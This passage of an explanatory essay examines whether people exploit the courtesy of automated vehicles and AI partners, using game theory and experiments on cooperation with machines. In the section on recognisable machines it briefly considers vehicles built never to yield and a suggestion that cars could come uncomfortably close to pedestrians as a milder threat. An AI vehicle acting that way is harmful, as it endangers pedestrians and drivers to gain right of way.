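# Whether AI agents and people learn to exploit each other's cooperation: evidence from automated vehicles

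## What counts as exploiting a cooperative norm?

Automated vehicles now share public roads with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Their software does all the driving while engaged, unlike driver assistance, which a person must supervise. Traffic among people depends on courtesy as well as law. Drivers yield when they don't have to, take turns and let others in. Software may learn to exploit this courtesy without returning it, and people may learn to exploit vehicles that always give way. Evidence on either is hard to interpret without a definition that distinguishes exploiting courtesy from ordinary driving.

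Suppose a car is waiting at the end of a side road while a slow queue passes. A driver in the queue brakes to let the car in, losing a few seconds and gaining nothing. The driver who was let in may later leave gaps for other people, or may keep taking gaps without ever leaving one. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, start from much the same scene and ask whether people would still stop if the car on the side road were a self-driving car with no passengers.

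### Definitions

The driver who braked followed a cooperative norm, a shared expectation that people accept a small inconvenience for others, such as letting a car merge, because others do the same. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe that others follow it and that others think people ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is just as widespread, but it is only a habit, because people would go on doing it whatever their neighbours did.

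Courtesy in traffic seems to depend on how other drivers behave. For *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour*, Mujcic and Leibbrandt staged merges in a large shopping-centre car park in Brisbane. An experimenter waited in a car to join the main lane while the researchers recorded who stopped. Of 157 drivers who had received no favour, 14.6% gave way. Of 159 drivers whom a second experimenter had just let out of a side lane, 32.1% gave way. The researchers call this indirect reciprocity, meaning that people pass a favour on to a stranger. They could not rule out that seeing someone stop reminded drivers of the custom. Drivers also stopped more often when it was less trouble. Among those who had received no favour, 4% stopped when the road was clear, compared with 56% when traffic was slow.

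The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone, in the general sense, as taking unfair advantage of them. Some ways of taking advantage are harmless, such as attacking a chess opponent's weak defence. For traffic, a narrower definition is enough. One road user exploits another by taking a benefit because they expect the other to cooperate, when this leaves the other worse off and the benefit is not returned. An example is a driver who accepts every gap but never leaves one for others.

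Free-riding exploits the cooperation of a whole group rather than that of one partner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a person is tempted to free-ride when their benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when they would lose more by contributing than they would gain from it, and when their choice hardly affects what others do. Courtesy on a city's roads meets all three conditions. A driver who never stops for anyone still finds gaps, because the strangers who leave them don't know how that driver has treated others. A driver who leaves a gap loses time and gains almost nothing. One driver's refusal to stop will not noticeably change how often everyone else does.

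Assertiveness means claiming a turn or gap that one is entitled to or that custom allows, and is not in itself exploitation. A mixed population is a group in which people and AI agents affect each other's results. If software drives one of the two cars in the merge, the population is mixed, and either the software or the person could be the exploiter.

### A four-part test

An agent, human or machine, may be exploiting another's cooperation when it meets all of these conditions:

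1. It expects the other side to cooperate.
2. It gains from that cooperation.
3. It imposes a cost on the other side.
4. It would act differently if the other side stopped cooperating.

A program expects the other car to brake if it assigns a high probability to that and chooses its own move on that basis, which does not require a mind. Philosophers disagree about whether an exploiter's motives matter, but the test does not depend on motives, so it applies in the same way to people and programs.

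The third condition needs a baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes harmful exploitation as leaving victims worse off than they were and than they were entitled to be. Waiting for someone who has priority therefore does not meet the condition. British road guidance suggests a way to recognise what does. Under rule 133 of The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers who want to change lane should first make sure they will not force anyone else to change course or speed. The Highway Code's *Using the road* has a similar rule against overtaking where it would make another road user swerve or slow down. An observer can look for these forced changes at a merge or a junction.

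The fourth condition separates reliance on courtesy from disregard of other people. A driver who would pull out whether or not the approaching car braked is reckless, whereas an exploiter would wait if the car was clearly not going to brake. Engineers can test driving software for this by replaying a scene with the approaching car holding its speed. For a human driver, an observer has to compare behaviour across many encounters.

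But the courteous driver in the opening merge also meets all four conditions when taking the gap. The two drivers differ only in what they do afterwards. The test therefore identifies acts that could be exploitation, and checking the last part of the definition, "without returning it", requires a longer record of each driver's behaviour. About two thirds of the Brisbane drivers who had just received a favour drove past the next waiting car, but this does not prove they were exploiters, since they may have stopped for somebody else an hour later.

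Four common situations show where the lines fall.

**A perception error.** An automated vehicle fails to detect an approaching car and pulls out in front of it, so the other driver has to brake hard. The vehicle gains time and the other driver is worse off. But the first and fourth conditions fail, because the software had not detected anyone who could cooperate and would have pulled out even in front of a driver who refused to brake. Better sensing would fix this fault, which is perhaps more dangerous than exploitation. It would not stop exploitation, and could make it easier by helping the software predict who will brake.

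Suppose a driver on a main road carries on past a car at a give-way line. The main-road driver expects the other to wait and gains from it, but would brake if the car pulled out. This is assertiveness rather than exploitation, because the other driver is obliged to wait. The entitlement has limits, however, because the rules in The Highway Code never confer a right of way. They cover only when to yield, and drivers should yield whenever that could prevent an incident.

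In a rolling stop, a vehicle creeps over a stop line without halting. On an empty road this breaks a traffic law but harms nobody, so it is not exploitation. When there is cross traffic, whether it counts as exploitation depends on why the vehicle kept rolling. If the driver or the software counted on other cars to slow down, and would have stopped for one that clearly would not, the act meets all four conditions. Britain's official advice to drivers, in rule 147 of the Highway Code, is to slow down and hold back when someone pulls out into their path at a junction. The advice prevents collisions, and it also lowers the risk for anyone who pulls out on purpose.

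Where a lane closes, some drivers stay in it to the end and then join the front of the queue beside them. Many drivers in the queue resent this because, as a traffic psychologist explains in the Star Tribune's *Why can't Minnesotans zipper merge*, they see late mergers as impatient rule breakers cutting in. Yet late merging is the recommended practice in heavy, slow traffic. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Zipper merge* advises drivers to use both lanes up to the merge point and then alternate, which can shorten the backup by as much as 40%. The Highway Code also recommends merging in turn at very low speed, though not at high speed. A late merger who takes one turn is being assertive, but one who pushes in ahead of turn, relying on the next driver to brake, meets the test for exploitation. So does a driver who always merges late but closes the gap when others try it. The case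 is less clear where nearly everyone moves over early, because drivers there disagree about which norm is in force.

### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, are simple models of these situations. In the chicken game, each side does best by going while the other yields, and both do worst if both go. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Karpus and colleagues used both games in experiments in which each participant chose once, without knowing the partner's choice. Each point was worth two US cents. In the tables below, the first number in each cell goes to the player whose choices label the rows.

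Chicken:

| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Go | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| Defect | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

A single merge looks more like the game of chicken, since the worst result for both drivers is that neither gives way. The fit is not exact, because the payoff table gives both players a good result whenever both yield. Two drivers do get a good result if they both ease off and merge smoothly, but if each stops and waves the other on, they only waste time.

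What a self-interested driver should do in chicken depends on how likely the other is to yield. Call that chance *p*. Going earns 100 points if the other yields and nothing otherwise, so on average it earns 100*p*. Yielding earns 70 if the other yields and 20 if the other goes:

70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 50*p*

Going has a higher expected value than yielding when 100*p* > 20 + 50*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other side yields. This simplifies to *p* > 0.4, so the break-even probability is 0.4.

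The same figure can be found from what each choice gains. Yielding saves 20 points if the other driver goes, and going adds 30 if the other driver yields, so the break-even probability that the other driver yields is 20/(20 + 30). Real collisions are much worse than a score of zero, and a heavier penalty raises this threshold. If a crash scores −1,000 instead of 0, yielding saves 1,020 points when the other driver goes, and the break-even probability becomes 1,020/1,050, or about 0.97. A driver would then need to be nearly sure that the other will yield before going.

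A machine that is certain to yield provides that assurance. With *p* equal to 1, going earns 100 and yielding earns 70. The size of the crash penalty no longer matters because a crash cannot happen, so in a single meeting, a player who cares only about points has no reason to yield. By going instead of yielding, the player gains 30 points and the machine's side loses 50. On real roads, yielding is never certain, because a vehicle programmed always to yield can still fail to see another car or stop in time. Where a crash would be severe, even a small doubt can keep a careful driver from going.

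In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 30 points more than cooperating whether the partner cooperates (100 against 70) or defects (30 against 0), so there is no break-even probability and a player's beliefs about the partner make no difference. This game is closer than chicken to the problem of maintaining courtesy across a whole city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many free-rider problems have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Chicken involves a conflict of interests but no free-riding, because the players don't jointly produce a good that one of them could decline to contribute to. A driver who never stops saves time whatever other drivers do, but if all drivers do the same, everyone waits longer at side roads.

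### Why people usually hold back

Repetition, reputation, guilt and punishment give people reasons for courtesy that the points in a single game leave out. When the same people keep meeting, a driver who refuses today can expect a refusal tomorrow, so self-interest alone can support cooperation. Reputation extends this to anyone who sees or hears about what a driver did. Guilt can affect drivers even when nobody is watching. An older sociological theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people who have internalised a norm feel guilt or shame at the prospect of breaking it. Punishment in traffic is mostly mild. Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt and the unpleasantness of angry looks may be enough to sustain courtesy between drivers. Some drivers also use the horn, though the Highway Code says never to sound it aggressively.

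The evidence on reputation is mixed. The University of Queensland's *After you or out of my way?* (2011) reports a study of about 1,000 Brisbane commuters in which roughly 40% let a car in from a side road. The figure was 33% for lone drivers and 60% for those with a passenger, which the researchers took as a sign that being watched encourages politeness. Passengers made no difference in the later car-park experiment, where 14% of accompanied drivers and 15% of lone drivers stopped when they had received no favour. Neither study assigned passengers at random, and people travelling together may be in less of a hurry.

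Some of these supports weaken more than others when the other car drives itself. If the car is empty, no one inside can give an angry look. In one of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, participants who exploited a kind AI partner also reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a person. Repeated meetings can even discourage courtesy. If a vehicle always yields, however people treat it, they become surer each time that it will yield again. Passengers and bystanders can still think badly of the human driver, and traffic law still applies.

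When an automated vehicle exploits people's cooperation, its software feels no guilt, and an angry look changes nothing unless the designers have programmed a response to it. People may still hold the machine responsible. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) cites a series of studies in which people blamed AI systems and robots in certain contexts. Such blame affects how a vehicle drives only if it leads the company to change the software, for instance through complaints, lost customers or fines. People can also stop giving way to automated vehicles if they can tell which vehicles are automated.

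## What does game theory predict when people and machines share a road?

In a single game of chicken, a player who is sure the other side will yield does better by going. Automated vehicles could make people sure of this far more often. The outcome on a whole street, where strangers keep meeting, depends on how many vehicles are automated, whether people can tell which ones are, and how people learn what the software does.

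### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies game theory to pedestrians crossing the road, starting with how they interact with human drivers. At a crossing without signals, a pedestrian can step out or wait, and a driver can keep going or yield. Stepping out saves time if the driver yields but may be fatal otherwise, so the pedestrian has to judge the odds of survival in an instant (UC Santa Cruz, *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). Few drivers want to hit anyone, but any of them may be drunk, distracted or a sociopath. Pedestrians also have far more to lose from a collision. According to Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), they therefore give way on most streets, even when they have priority.

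Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that stepping out is riskier in a city where pedestrians normally wait, which gives them more reason to wait. Game theorists call such a self-sustaining pattern a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first player goes and the second yields, and another with the roles reversed.

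A good way to win at chicken is to seem willing to die rather than swerve. A car driven by software that obeys the law and avoids collisions whenever possible cannot make that threat. Millard-Ball said in the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* that manufacturers have a strong reason to keep the car cautious, because they would face heavy liability for hitting people. The pedestrian knows that the car will stop, so the danger that kept people on the kerb disappears, but only where the car can see far enough ahead and is going slowly enough to brake in time.

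*Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, by Yoo and Slavkovik, restates the argument formally. If the car always stops, stepping out cannot lead to a collision. The pedestrian then does better by going than by waiting in every case, and the car's best response is to stop, so the game is no longer chicken.

Some of the behaviour that game theory predicts is only assertiveness. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing claims a priority that the law already grants, but stepping out between crossings to make a car brake could be exploitation.

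Millard-Ball describes three possible outcomes for cities. In the first, which he calls pedestrian supremacy, people cross wherever they like, children play in residential streets, and cars drop their passengers at the edge of busy districts. For passengers, a trip through the centre would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". In the second, cities protect traffic speeds by removing crossings, putting up fences and fining jaywalkers. In the third, people keep driving themselves, because a human driver still poses a credible threat to anyone who steps into the road. In Barker's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* (2017), Millard-Ball suggests a compromise in which cars drive themselves on motorways and return control to people in city centres. He adds that the model is "certainly not a prediction", since several outcomes are possible.

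### A population with unlabelled machines

The crossing argument concerns one pedestrian and one car. To see what happens in a mixed population, suppose road users meet in random pairs and play the chicken game of Karpus and colleagues, in which the break-even probability is 0.4.

Without machines, people end up yielding 40% of the time. If they yielded more often, going would earn more points than yielding and some would switch to it, and the reverse would happen if they yielded less often. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* identifies this mixture as the only evolutionarily stable outcome of chicken, meaning that a small group playing differently cannot displace it. Each person earns an average of 40 points per meeting.

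Next, let a share *m* of road users be automated vehicles that always yield and look like any other car. If people yield at a rate *y*, the chance that a randomly chosen road user yields is *m* + (1 − *m*)*y*. People have no reason to change their behaviour when that chance equals 0.4, which gives:

*y* = (0.4 − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

When a tenth of road users are machines, people yield 33% of the time. At 40%, they stop yielding altogether.

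Until machines make up 40% of road users, people yield less by exactly enough to offset the machines' yielding. The chance of meeting someone who yields therefore stays at 40%, and both people and machines average 40 points. Above that share, machines score lower than people. If half of road users are machines, people always go and average 50 points, while the machines average 45. This is consistent with Millard-Ball's remark, in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), that asserting one's right of way becomes worthwhile once there are "enough" self-driving cars.

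If the machines never yield, all the yielding has to come from people. The condition becomes (1 − *m*)*y* = 0.4, so:

*y* = 0.4/(1 − *m*)

People then yield 44% of the time when a tenth of road users are machines, and always when the share reaches 60%. Up to that share, the machines gain no advantage over people, because they lose in collisions what they win from those who yield. Above it, they do worse than people. At a share of 70%, for example, machines average 30 points and people average 35.

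### When people can recognise the machines

The result changes if people can recognize automated vehicles by a label or roof sensors, because they can then yield at different rates to machines and to people. They always go if they know the vehicle will yield, which earns them 100 points rather than 70, and always yield if they know it will never yield, which earns them 20 points rather than 0. With each other, they still yield 40% of the time.

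The table covers only meetings between a machine and a person, with machines making up a tenth of road users.

| Machine's policy | Can people recognise it? | How often people yield to it | Machine's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | No | 33% | 37 |
| Always yields | Yes | 0% | 20 |
| Never yields | No | 44% | 44 |
| Never yields | Yes | 100% | 100 |

Being recognisable therefore leaves a cautious machine open to exploitation and benefits a machine committed to going. It also changes people's average earnings, which rise from 40 to 46 points when the recognisable machines always yield and fall to 38 when they never do.

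Two machines committed to never yielding will collide when they meet, unless their makers give them a rule for deciding who goes. Under the four-part test for exploitation, such a machine is reckless rather than exploitative, because it would go even if people stopped yielding. The company behind it could still be exploiting people if it chose the policy because it expected them to get out of the way.

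A machine can benefit even if it sometimes yields. In this game, people should yield to any recognisable machine that yields less than 40% of the time. With the heavier crash penalty of −1,000 points, the break-even probability is about 0.97, so people should yield even to a recognisable machine that yields 96% of the time. The *Sequential Chicken* model uses this idea. In Soni and Fox (2026), *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, the car and the pedestrian approach each other in small steps, and at each step the car keeps some chance, perhaps tiny, of not yielding. Deliberately risking a collision is hard to defend, and Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close to people could serve as a milder threat.

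Hiding the label protects a cautious machine instead. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, notes that Millard-Ball's conclusion depends on people being able to identify automated cars, and that Volvo planned to leave the cars in its pilot programme unmarked. Yoo and Slavkovik calculate how much this uncertainty matters when some automated vehicles stop for pedestrians, others do not, and nobody can tell them apart. Let *c* be the value to the pedestrian of crossing at once, *e* the value of waiting and *a* the value of being hit. Stepping out pays only if the share of vehicles that stop is at least:

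(*e* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

If crossing at once is worth 10, waiting 0 and being hit −990, the threshold is 99%. Below it, pedestrians wait for every vehicle. Above it, whether they step out or keep waiting depends on custom, because vehicles that expect them to wait will keep going. Even then, vehicles that do not stop will hit some of the people who step out. The same uncertainty can arise with human drivers. In *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a cyclist at a junction does not know whether a cautious machine or a possibly distracted person is controlling an approaching vehicle.

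### Where the predictions fail

The population figures assume random meetings, fixed payoffs, no memory and people who maximise their points. None of these assumptions describes real traffic exactly, and a different part of the result depends on each one.

The uniform yielding rate of 33% assumes that people and machines meet at random, but automated taxis may cluster in a city centre. Suppose a quarter of all meetings take place there, machines that always yield make up 40% of road users there, and there are no machines elsewhere. Machines are still a tenth of the total, but people who know where they are would never yield in the centre and would yield 40% of the time outside it. Location works as a label because people can use it to judge how likely they are to be facing a machine. Road layout can have a similar effect. Where a sign tells one driver to wait, people can settle on a convention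 about who goes, and the 40% yielding rate no longer describes their behaviour.

With the payoff for a crash fixed at −1,000, people in an all-human population would yield about 97% of the time. If a tenth of road users were unlabelled machines that always yield, people's rate would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. The large drop in yielding therefore appears only when nearly every vehicle is a cautious machine. The effect of machines that never yield grows, because a share of about 3% is enough to make everyone else yield. Millard-Ball describes something similar on present streets, where a few drunk or inattentive drivers keep careful pedestrians waiting. Machines that people recognise as likely to yield also gain some protection, because someone who thinks a machine will stop 95 times in 100 should still wait for it.

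If road users remember each other, it matters whether the machine responds to how people treat it. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players. In early studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more with programs that copied their last move than with programs that cooperated at a fixed rate. The prediction that people always go first when they meet a cautious machine might therefore not hold for a vehicle that could recognise people and stop giving way to those who exploited it. A vehicle that always yields gains nothing from memory, because people only become more certain that it will yield. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* tested repeated chicken and prisoner's dilemma games against computer partners, and its model could explain how people played only if it included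 a trust mechanism.

The experiment these payoffs come from contradicts the assumption that people maximise points. In the chicken game, Karpus and colleagues found that 69% of participants yielded to a human partner and 56% to an AI partner, whereas point-maximisers would settle at 40%. Against a partner who yields 69% of the time, going earns 69 points on average and yielding earns 54.5, so the participants who yielded gave up 14.5 points, or 29 US cents. The prediction that everyone goes against a partner known to always yield therefore looks too strong for people like these. The experiment did not test it, however, because the AI partner copied human choices and did not always yield.

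The model also leaves out part of the effect of knowing that a partner is a machine. In the model, this knowledge matters only because it changes what people expect the partner to do. But 67% of participants expected a human partner to yield and 70% expected the AI to, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants still yielded less when they knew their partner was a machine.

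People also depart from equilibrium in more realistic encounters. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023), 32 pairs of people met repeatedly in linked simulators, one driving and the other on foot. All of them were asked to imagine that they were late for an important meeting. At zebra crossings, nine of the pedestrians went first every time, however close the car was. Where there was no zebra crossing, three pedestrians never went first. Two models built on the Nash equilibrium fitted this behaviour poorly. A model in which both sides adjust their expectations gradually and sometimes pick the worse option had about two thirds less prediction error than the simplest equilibrium model, though part of the gain came from more realistic payoffs. The direction of the game-theoretic predictions may therefore be more reliable than the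 percentages.

### How people learn what a machine will do

In the games so far, people already know how the machines behave. On a real road they have to learn this from encounters, and how many they need depends on how bad a mistake would be and on what they believe at the start.

In the version of the merge where a crash scores −1,000, a driver has to be more than 97% sure that the other will yield. A driver with no prior idea how likely that is could use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another yield as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* yields in a row. The estimate starts at one half and passes the threshold after 34 encounters. If a crash scores −10,000, passing the threshold takes 334 encounters.

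A driver who already suspects that the machine always yields learns this much faster. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine always yields, and otherwise expects it to yield half the time. Each yield is twice as likely if the machine always yields, so eight in a row raise the driver's estimate from 10% to about 97%. A driver who starts at 50% reaches about the same estimate after five.

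People learn to exploit computer players in the laboratory. March reports that they often managed it even when they knew little about the program beforehand, and sometimes when the program was itself learning. Most of these studies used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and ran them for 100 rounds or more, though people may have learned in fewer. Some programs were hard to exploit. In one market experiment, people could not beat a simple algorithm that imitated others. A wrong guess in these laboratory games costs only a little money, so people can experiment freely.

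A wrong guess on the road can cause an injury, which slows learning. People need to be more confident before they go, and they avoid the attempts that would teach them most. A pedestrian who waits for a car to pass does not find out whether it would have stopped.

An experiment by Soni and Fox suggests that people can become more aggressive when someone else takes responsibility for safety. They asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a small automated vehicle that sometimes did not yield. It moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a safety operator on board could cut the power. The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians in those crossings all said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without one. They were testing a person rather than the software, but trust in automatic braking could encourage people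 in the same way. Cautious people can also test a car with less risk, for instance by stepping out while it is still far away or moving at walking pace.

Stories and videos let thousands of people learn from a risk that one person took. A clip of a car stopping for someone who walks out in front of it shows viewers that such cars exist, and in the calculation above, people who already suspect this learn faster. Reports of cars failing to yield also spread, and under the rule of succession, one failure doubles the number of yields needed to pass the 97% threshold, from 34 to 68. Videos are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to share a surprising encounter than an ordinary one.

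People differ, so a driver who has met one polite stranger knows little about the next. But if every vehicle in a fleet runs the same program, an encounter with one is evidence about all the others, and 34 people who each meet a different car can together learn as much as one person who meets the same car 34 times. A software update can make what they learned out of date across the whole fleet. Both points are inferences from how fleets work, not experimental results, and they hold only if the software responds the same way to different people and places.

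### Predictions that data could refute

If people exploit automated vehicles because they know these vehicles yield, they should be bolder only towards vehicles they can recognise as automated. Researchers could test this by comparing marked and unmarked cars running the same software. If people were equally bold towards both, that would count against the explanation, unless they could recognise the unmarked cars by how they drove. Comparing ordinary human-driven cars with human-driven cars that look automated would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the driving.

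Game theory also predicts that people who have met a cautious fleet many times will leave it less room than newcomers do, and that this change will come sooner where videos of the fleet are common. If people are instead boldest in the first weeks and then lose interest, curiosity is a better explanation than learned exploitation. A study would need to follow the same people over time, because those who often meet automated vehicles may live in busier places and take more risks anyway.

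Game theory also predicts that people will be more careful when a mistake could do more harm. They should take more liberties with automated cars at low speeds and in clear view, where a car can easily stop, than on fast roads or near blind corners. If a company makes its software more assertive, people who notice the change should become more careful around all of that company's cars, including ones they have never encountered.

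## Do people exploit AI partners more than human ones in experiments?

In the game theory above, a player treats a person and a machine alike if both are equally likely to cooperate. Experiments with small cash prizes suggest that many people instead cooperate less with a machine, even when they expect it to cooperate about as often as a person. Researchers call this shortfall the machine penalty. Other experiments found a small penalty or none, and differences in design explain much of the disagreement. All of this evidence comes from games rather than behavior on roads.

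### One-shot games in the United States

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in 2019 and 2020 with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game once, for a bonus of up to two dollars, and knew whether the partner was a person or an AI agent. The agent was a simple program that cooperated as often as people in the same role had. In most of the experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to respond to the outcomes of its decisions much as people do.

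People might cooperate less with a machine because they distrust it, expecting it to be selfish and wanting to protect themselves. Or they might expect it to cooperate and feel freer to exploit it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked participants in eight of the experiments what they expected their partner to do.

The Trust game most clearly separates exploitation from distrust. The first player can end the game, giving each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, giving each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The first player has already cooperated when the second player chooses, so distrust cannot explain a refusal to share. Among second players, 75% shared with a person and 34% with the AI.

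| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants did not expect significantly more or less cooperation from AI than from people in any of these games. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, they had to choose without knowing their partner's move, so distrust could have played a part. But even among those who expected their partner to cooperate, fewer cooperated with AI than with people (54% compared with 71% in the prisoner's dilemma, and 57% compared with 73% in chicken). This differs from ordinary bias against outsiders. In earlier research with the same kinds of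 games, people cooperated less with members of other groups because they expected less cooperation from them.

A wish to beat machines may also have played a small part, but it is too weak to account for the gap in the Trust game. The Stag Hunt game tests this. Two players who cooperate get 100 points each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 50. Someone who expects the partner to cooperate therefore gives up 50 points by defecting, but finishes 50 points ahead of the partner. A player who mainly wanted to outdo a machine might accept that loss, but few participants did. The cooperation rate was 86% with a person and 80% with the AI, a difference that was not significant. Among those who expected cooperation, the rate fell slightly, from 98% with a person to 91% with the AI, which the researchers attribute to participants' lower confidence in their predictions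 about the AI.

In the Trust game, a first player who hands over the decision may be hoping for 70 points rather than being kind, so second players may feel they owe nothing in return. For the ninth experiment, the researchers designed a game called Reciprocity, in which one of the moves can only be an act of kindness. Player one and then player two choose whether to stop or continue. Player two takes a risk by continuing and cannot earn more than by stopping. If both continue, player one either splits four stars equally, each worth 50 cents, or keeps them all. Of the participants who reached this choice, 43% split the stars when playing with a person and 22% when playing with the AI.

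In the experiment mentioned earlier, people felt less guilty about exploiting a kind AI than a kind person, so guilt may be part of what protects human partners. But participants were asked about guilt only after the game, so their low guilt could also be a result of how they justified a choice they had already made.

The Trust result is the strongest. The gap is large, and participants remained keen to exploit the AI in two further experiments with 422 people. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and chicken is weaker. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In two further chicken experiments with 214 people, participants exploited the AI somewhat less. The researchers ran these during the COVID-19 pandemic and think participants had become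 more cautious and cooperative in general. This uncertainty matters for traffic because chicken is the game that most resembles a merge.

### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using a translation of the original instructions. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games. In Japan, 66% of second players in the Trust game shared with a person and 56% with the AI, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated 41% of the time with people and 42% with the AI.

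Participants also rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited an AI, Japanese players gave an average rating of 2.5 and American players 0.7. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, so Japanese players reported more guilt about exploiting an AI than Americans did about exploiting a person.

The researchers conclude that people in Japan do not exploit machines more than they exploit humans, but their data support only the weaker claim that the gap in cooperation is smaller there than in the United States. Across the two games combined, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and 69% with people, a difference in the same direction as in the United States. It was not significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The difference between the countries was clear in the Trust game but not significant in the prisoner's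 dilemma.

It is also uncertain how much of this is due to culture, which the study defines only as the country where participants lived. The American data came from 2019 and the Japanese data from 2021, after the start of a pandemic that may have made people more cooperative. The two groups also came from different online platforms. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues suggest that guilt restrains people in Japan, and cite earlier research in which Japanese respondents were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions. They acknowledge that their own evidence for this is only correlational.

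Even so, the comparison gives reason to doubt that the American figures apply to people in general. The researchers expect automated taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York if the results hold outside the laboratory.

### Similar cooperation rates, different motives

People can exploit AI partners more than human ones even when they cooperate with both at almost the same rate overall. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) asked 402 people in the United Kingdom to play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners, each labelled by type (human or AI) and gender. Participants cooperated with people 50.7% of the time and with AI partners 47.8% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

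Their reasons for defecting were different, however. When participants defected against a person, they had expected that person to cooperate in 29.9% of cases. Against an AI, the figure was 41.1%. Multiplying these shares by the defection rates gives the share of all choices:

| Choice | With a person | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defected, expecting cooperation | 15% | 21% |
| Defected, expecting defection | 35% | 31% |

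Participants exploited AI partners more than human ones but distrusted them less, and these differences largely cancelled out in the overall cooperation rate. An experiment that measured only that rate would have missed them. Bazazi and colleagues count every defection by someone who expected their partner to cooperate as exploitation. The four-part test is stricter, because some of these players might have defected even if they had expected their partner to defect.

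The gender labels had a larger effect on cooperation than the AI label did. Participants cooperated with 62% of human partners and 55% of AI partners labelled female, compared with 39% of human partners and 40% of AI partners labelled male. Participants exploited female-labelled AI most often. They expected these partners to cooperate, and some took advantage of it, whereas they defected against male-labelled partners mostly out of distrust. Making a machine seem kinder may therefore lead people both to cooperate with it more and to exploit it more.

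Men cooperated with 48% of human partners and 43% of AI partners, while women cooperated with both at about the same rate. The earlier American experiments found no consistent differences by gender, so this gender difference may not hold elsewhere.

### When a person receives the machine's earnings

In most of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, nobody received the points that the AI earned, whereas an automated vehicle usually works for somebody. In two of the follow-up experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Participants in the Trust game still exploited the AI. But an institution is a remote beneficiary, and people might be kinder to a machine that was playing for another person.

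In the working paper *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory. Their artificial agent behaved like a human player and played on behalf of a real person. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human partner. When they played the game for a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent. The researchers also recorded participants' expectations and concluded that people were more likely to exploit the agent when they thought it would cooperate.

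Having a human beneficiary therefore does not fully protect a machine from exploitation. How much it helps is unclear, because the experiment compared human partners with an agent playing for a person but did not include an agent playing for nobody. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite other research in which people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined what a real person earned. However, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was making decisions for their partner.

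These results suggest that people take some account of the person behind a machine, but less than if they were dealing with that person directly. A passenger in an automated taxi is in much the same position as the person behind the machine.

### Groups in which individual choices are hidden

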